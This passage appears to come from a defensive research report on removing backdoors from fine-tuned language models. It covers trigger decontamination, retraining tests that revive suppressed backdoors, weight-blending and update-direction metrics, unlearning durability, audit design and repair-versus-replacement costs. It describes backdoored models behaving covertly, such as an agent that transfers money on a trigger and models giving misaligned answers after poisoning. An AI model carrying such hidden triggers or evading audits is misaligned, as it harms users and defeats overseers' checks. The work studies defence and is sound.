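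Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their results don't show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models contain a backdoor.

Later work confirms that general safety training is unreliable, but also shows that some backdoors are easy to remove. In the NEEDLE tests, clean fine-tuning removed most of Qwen's insult backdoors but hardly affected its refusal backdoors, while training on triggered prompts nearly eliminated both. Removal seems to depend heavily on whether training activates the backdoor, which usually requires the trigger.

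A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B that use tools for tasks such as banking. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the remaining cases, the original trigger still worked at least partly, or it set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead. After the researchers trained the models to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

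After a repair, a model may still recognise a trigger that it no longer acts on. Huang and colleagues trained an agent to transfer money whenever it saw an internet address in a certain range. Once repaired, it did the user's task normally, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten predictions that the researchers decoded from its intermediate layers. This is only one example, and they calibrated the decoding tool on the backdoor's own training data, which may have made such words easier to find.

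### Retraining the repaired model

A retraining test looks for such remnants by trying to revive the behaviour. The defender trains a copy of the repaired model on a few examples of the bad behaviour, gives a clean model the same training, and compares the two after k steps:

gap(k) = ASR_repaired(k) − ASR_clean(k)

If the repair removed the backdoor, the gap between the repaired model and a clean one should stay close to zero. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster than the clean one, something useful to the backdoor probably remains. The test needs a clean model for comparison because almost any model will learn a backdoor from enough examples. Since 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for one backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a test of a similar model should use fewer.

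Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 images, most of them clean. The backdoored images numbered less than 1% of those in the attacker's original training data. Average ASR returned to about 82% in models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which deletes neurons that are sensitive to small changes, and to about 85% in models repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean models stayed at a low ASR after the same training.

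In the repair that held best, Min and colleagues showed the models images containing the exact trigger, with the correct labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after retraining. A method that used a reconstructed trigger was less durable. Methods such as DeCNIP may have the same weakness, because they also work from a substitute trigger, which may activate only part of what the real trigger uses.

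Min and colleagues also revived the backdoors without changing the repaired models' weights, raising the attack success rate by about 66 percentage points on average. Remnants of a backdoor can therefore be a risk even if nobody trains the model again.

The closest equivalent for a pruned language model is a test by Orgad and colleagues. They used B-TAP to delete the weights that support harmful answers, then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, which largely restored harmful generation. But their automatic classifier overstated the recovery. When they asked for a poem praising a wartime genocide, the pruned Llama model wrote one condemning it and received a harmfulness score of 0.47. The unpruned model's poem, which did praise the genocide, scored 0.36.

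The researchers therefore had another model rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to a malicious user. The unpruned models had a median score of 9 after the same fine-tuning. The pruned models scored lower, and more of their answers looked like instructions but had little usable content. One answer used a single sentence to describe a tool for writing fake reviews, while the unpruned model gave a full specification.

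B-TAP's effect therefore partly survives retraining, but not enough to rely on if other people can fine-tune the model. The test measures how durable the pruning is, but it doesn't show how retraining would affect a pruned backdoor, because these models were never poisoned and an ordinary model can also write harmful answers once its refusals are gone.

More evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it, and that fine-tuning on related but harmless text can bring it back. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorised secret returned within one to three training steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited. That test trained the model on the secret itself, so the speed alone doesn't prove that the secret was still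 there. But a separate classifier also detected the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations.

Newer methods slow the return of knowledge to varying degrees. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) retrained models on 100 examples for up to 100 steps after they had unlearned hazardous biology. In one comparison, a model unlearned with the paper's own method scored 58.4% on a biology test after retraining, compared with 64.5% for an older method. Guessing would score 25%, so both had recovered a lot. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a better result. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, a model correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

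Slow recovery can also mean the repair broke the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, while others regained little because their general ability had already collapsed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that results can also depend on the format of the retraining examples and on how much the tester knows about the original unlearning. A defender should therefore check general ability first and try more than one kind of retraining data before concluding that a behaviour is gone.

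### Measuring what remains in the weights

A defender who kept the poisoned model can also test a repair without training anything. Min and colleagues blended the poisoned and repaired weights in different proportions and measured the ASR of each blend:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_poisoned + t · W_repaired

The blend is the repaired model at t = 1 and the poisoned model at t = 0. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% when the poisoned weights made up more than half of the blend. For the repair with the exact trigger, the ASR stayed low until the poisoned weights made up more than 80%. The repairs that were easiest to undo had apparently stopped too close to the poisoned model.

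This led Min and colleagues to a more durable repair, Path-Aware Minimization. It trains on images with a reconstructed trigger, but calculates each update at a point partway back towards the poisoned weights, which pushes the repaired model further from them. After the retraining test, average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% in four CIFAR-10 settings and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points in the main CIFAR-10 setting. A repair can therefore last even when the reconstructed trigger is only approximate, though Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

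A different check, by Yang and colleagues, requires the base model. They identify the directions D in the fine-tuning update that carry the backdoor, then measure how much of the update along those directions survives the repair:

r = Σ ‖ΔW′ D‖² / Σ ‖ΔW D‖²

ΔW is the update before the repair, ΔW′ is the update afterwards, and the sums run over the layers. The existing defences they tested on vision-language models, including clean fine-tuning and two pruning methods, left r at 0.93 or higher, even though some of them greatly reduced the ASR. Their own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 0.17. OrthoPurify deletes directions of exactly this kind, so the measure favours it. A low r doesn't replace a retraining test, but a value near 1 alongside a low ASR is a reason to suspect suppression.

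### Why the second audit should be different

If an audit finds a trigger and the defender weakens neurons until that trigger stops working, running the same audit again mostly confirms that the defender made the edit. The value of a pass depends on how often a suppressed backdoor would pass as well:

odds of removal after a pass = odds before × P(pass | removed) / P(pass | suppressed)

Passing the audit that guided a repair is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, because a model with a suppressed backdoor may pass almost as often. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that removal and suppression seem equally likely at first. If the original audit passes 99% of models with the backdoor removed and 95% of those with it suppressed, a pass raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 51%. A different test that passed 95% of the first group and 30% of the second would raise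 it to 76%.

The second audit should look for different signs of poisoning than the first. If the first searched for memorised strings, the second could compare activations with those of the base model. Ideally, the second auditor wouldn't know what the first one found. Attackers who anticipate a defence can weaken it, so a defender shouldn't rely on the same published test every time.

The second auditor should also look for additional backdoors. Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors in each model, then trained it to ignore one known trigger, which also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. An auditor who tested only the known trigger would have judged the repair successful and missed the remaining eight.

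### A pipeline with a perfect edit

Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 fine-tuned models in a collection contain a backdoor. An audit finds the trigger in 50 of them, and the edit always works once the defender knows the trigger. The other 50 stay poisoned, and the defender doesn't know which they are. If the audit finds the trigger in a share d of poisoned models and the edit succeeds in a share e of those, the share that stays poisoned is

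1 − d · e

With d at 0.5, raising the edit's success rate from 90% to 100% reduces this share from 55% to 50%. Raising d to 0.6 instead, with the edit still at 90%, reduces it to 46%. At these rates, the defender gains more from a modest improvement in the search than from perfecting the edit.

The assumption that an audit finds half of the triggers matches ToxScreen's token look-up, which ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. A real search would probably do worse, because the look-up's list of candidates included the trigger.

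A second audit that found half of the triggers the first one missed would leave 25 poisoned models. It would find fewer if both audits tended to miss the same kinds of trigger. For example, two searches for fixed strings would both tend to miss a trigger that is a topic.

Deleting the 50 detected models instead of repairing them would still leave the 50 undetected poisoned models. Replacing all 5,000 with clean base models would remove every backdoor that fine-tuning introduced, without any search for triggers, but the defender would lose the skills that fine-tuning taught the 4,900 clean models.

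### Choosing between repair and replacement

| Option | Who can use it | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the fine-tuning job | Fine-tuning provider | Turning away some honest customers | The audit misses the poison |
| Return to the base model | Provider, or a downloader who can identify the base | Losing what fine-tuning taught | The base is also poisoned |
| Retrain on filtered data | Provider or customer with the training data | Filtering and another training run | Enough poison gets through the filter |
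| Repair the weights | Anyone with the weights, usually with the trigger too | Some loss of capability, and the work of checking | The edit only suppresses the behaviour |

For a fine-tuning provider, which still has the original model, rejecting a suspicious job is simpler than proving that an edit has worked.

Retraining on filtered data keeps the useful skill, but the filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned examples. If it removes 90% of 500, 50 remain, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still showed emergent misalignment when the prompt resembled a coding task. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% without it. Testing with standard questions would therefore not reveal that the filter had failed. If the defender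 can't trust the source of the data, collecting new examples is safer than filtering the old ones.

Repair makes the most sense for someone who has downloaded a model with a valuable skill, knows the trigger, and can't obtain the training data or a clean equivalent. Yang and colleagues' defender has the original public weights, so even there a repair is worthwhile only if the fine-tuned skill is hard to reproduce. As a rough rule, repair is worth its cost if

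V > C + p · L

Repair is worthwhile only if the repaired model's extra value over the best clean alternative exceeds the cost of the repair and checks plus the expected loss from any remaining poison. Suppose the extra value is $20,000, the repair and checks cost $5,000, and there is a 5% chance that the poison will still cause harm. Repair is then worthwhile only if that harm would cause a loss below $300,000. It might be worthwhile for a model that drafts advertisements, but probably not for an agent with access to a company's passwords. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, the chance of harm is hard to estimate, and discarding the model is usually the better choice.

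### What providers and hosts say they do

Published descriptions of current practice focus on detection. Egler and colleagues, citing 2025 documents from OpenAI and Microsoft, list content filters for training data, evaluations of the fine-tuned model, and moderation of its answers during use. Filters and evaluations can stop a model before release, and moderation can block some harmful answers afterwards, but none repairs the weights.

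In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that it offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. Malware scanning looks for malicious code in a model's files, so it won't find a backdoor that the model learned in training. The backdoor scanner described earlier looks for these learned backdoors. Microsoft recommends combining that scanner with secure build and deployment systems, tests by people trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring once the model is in use.
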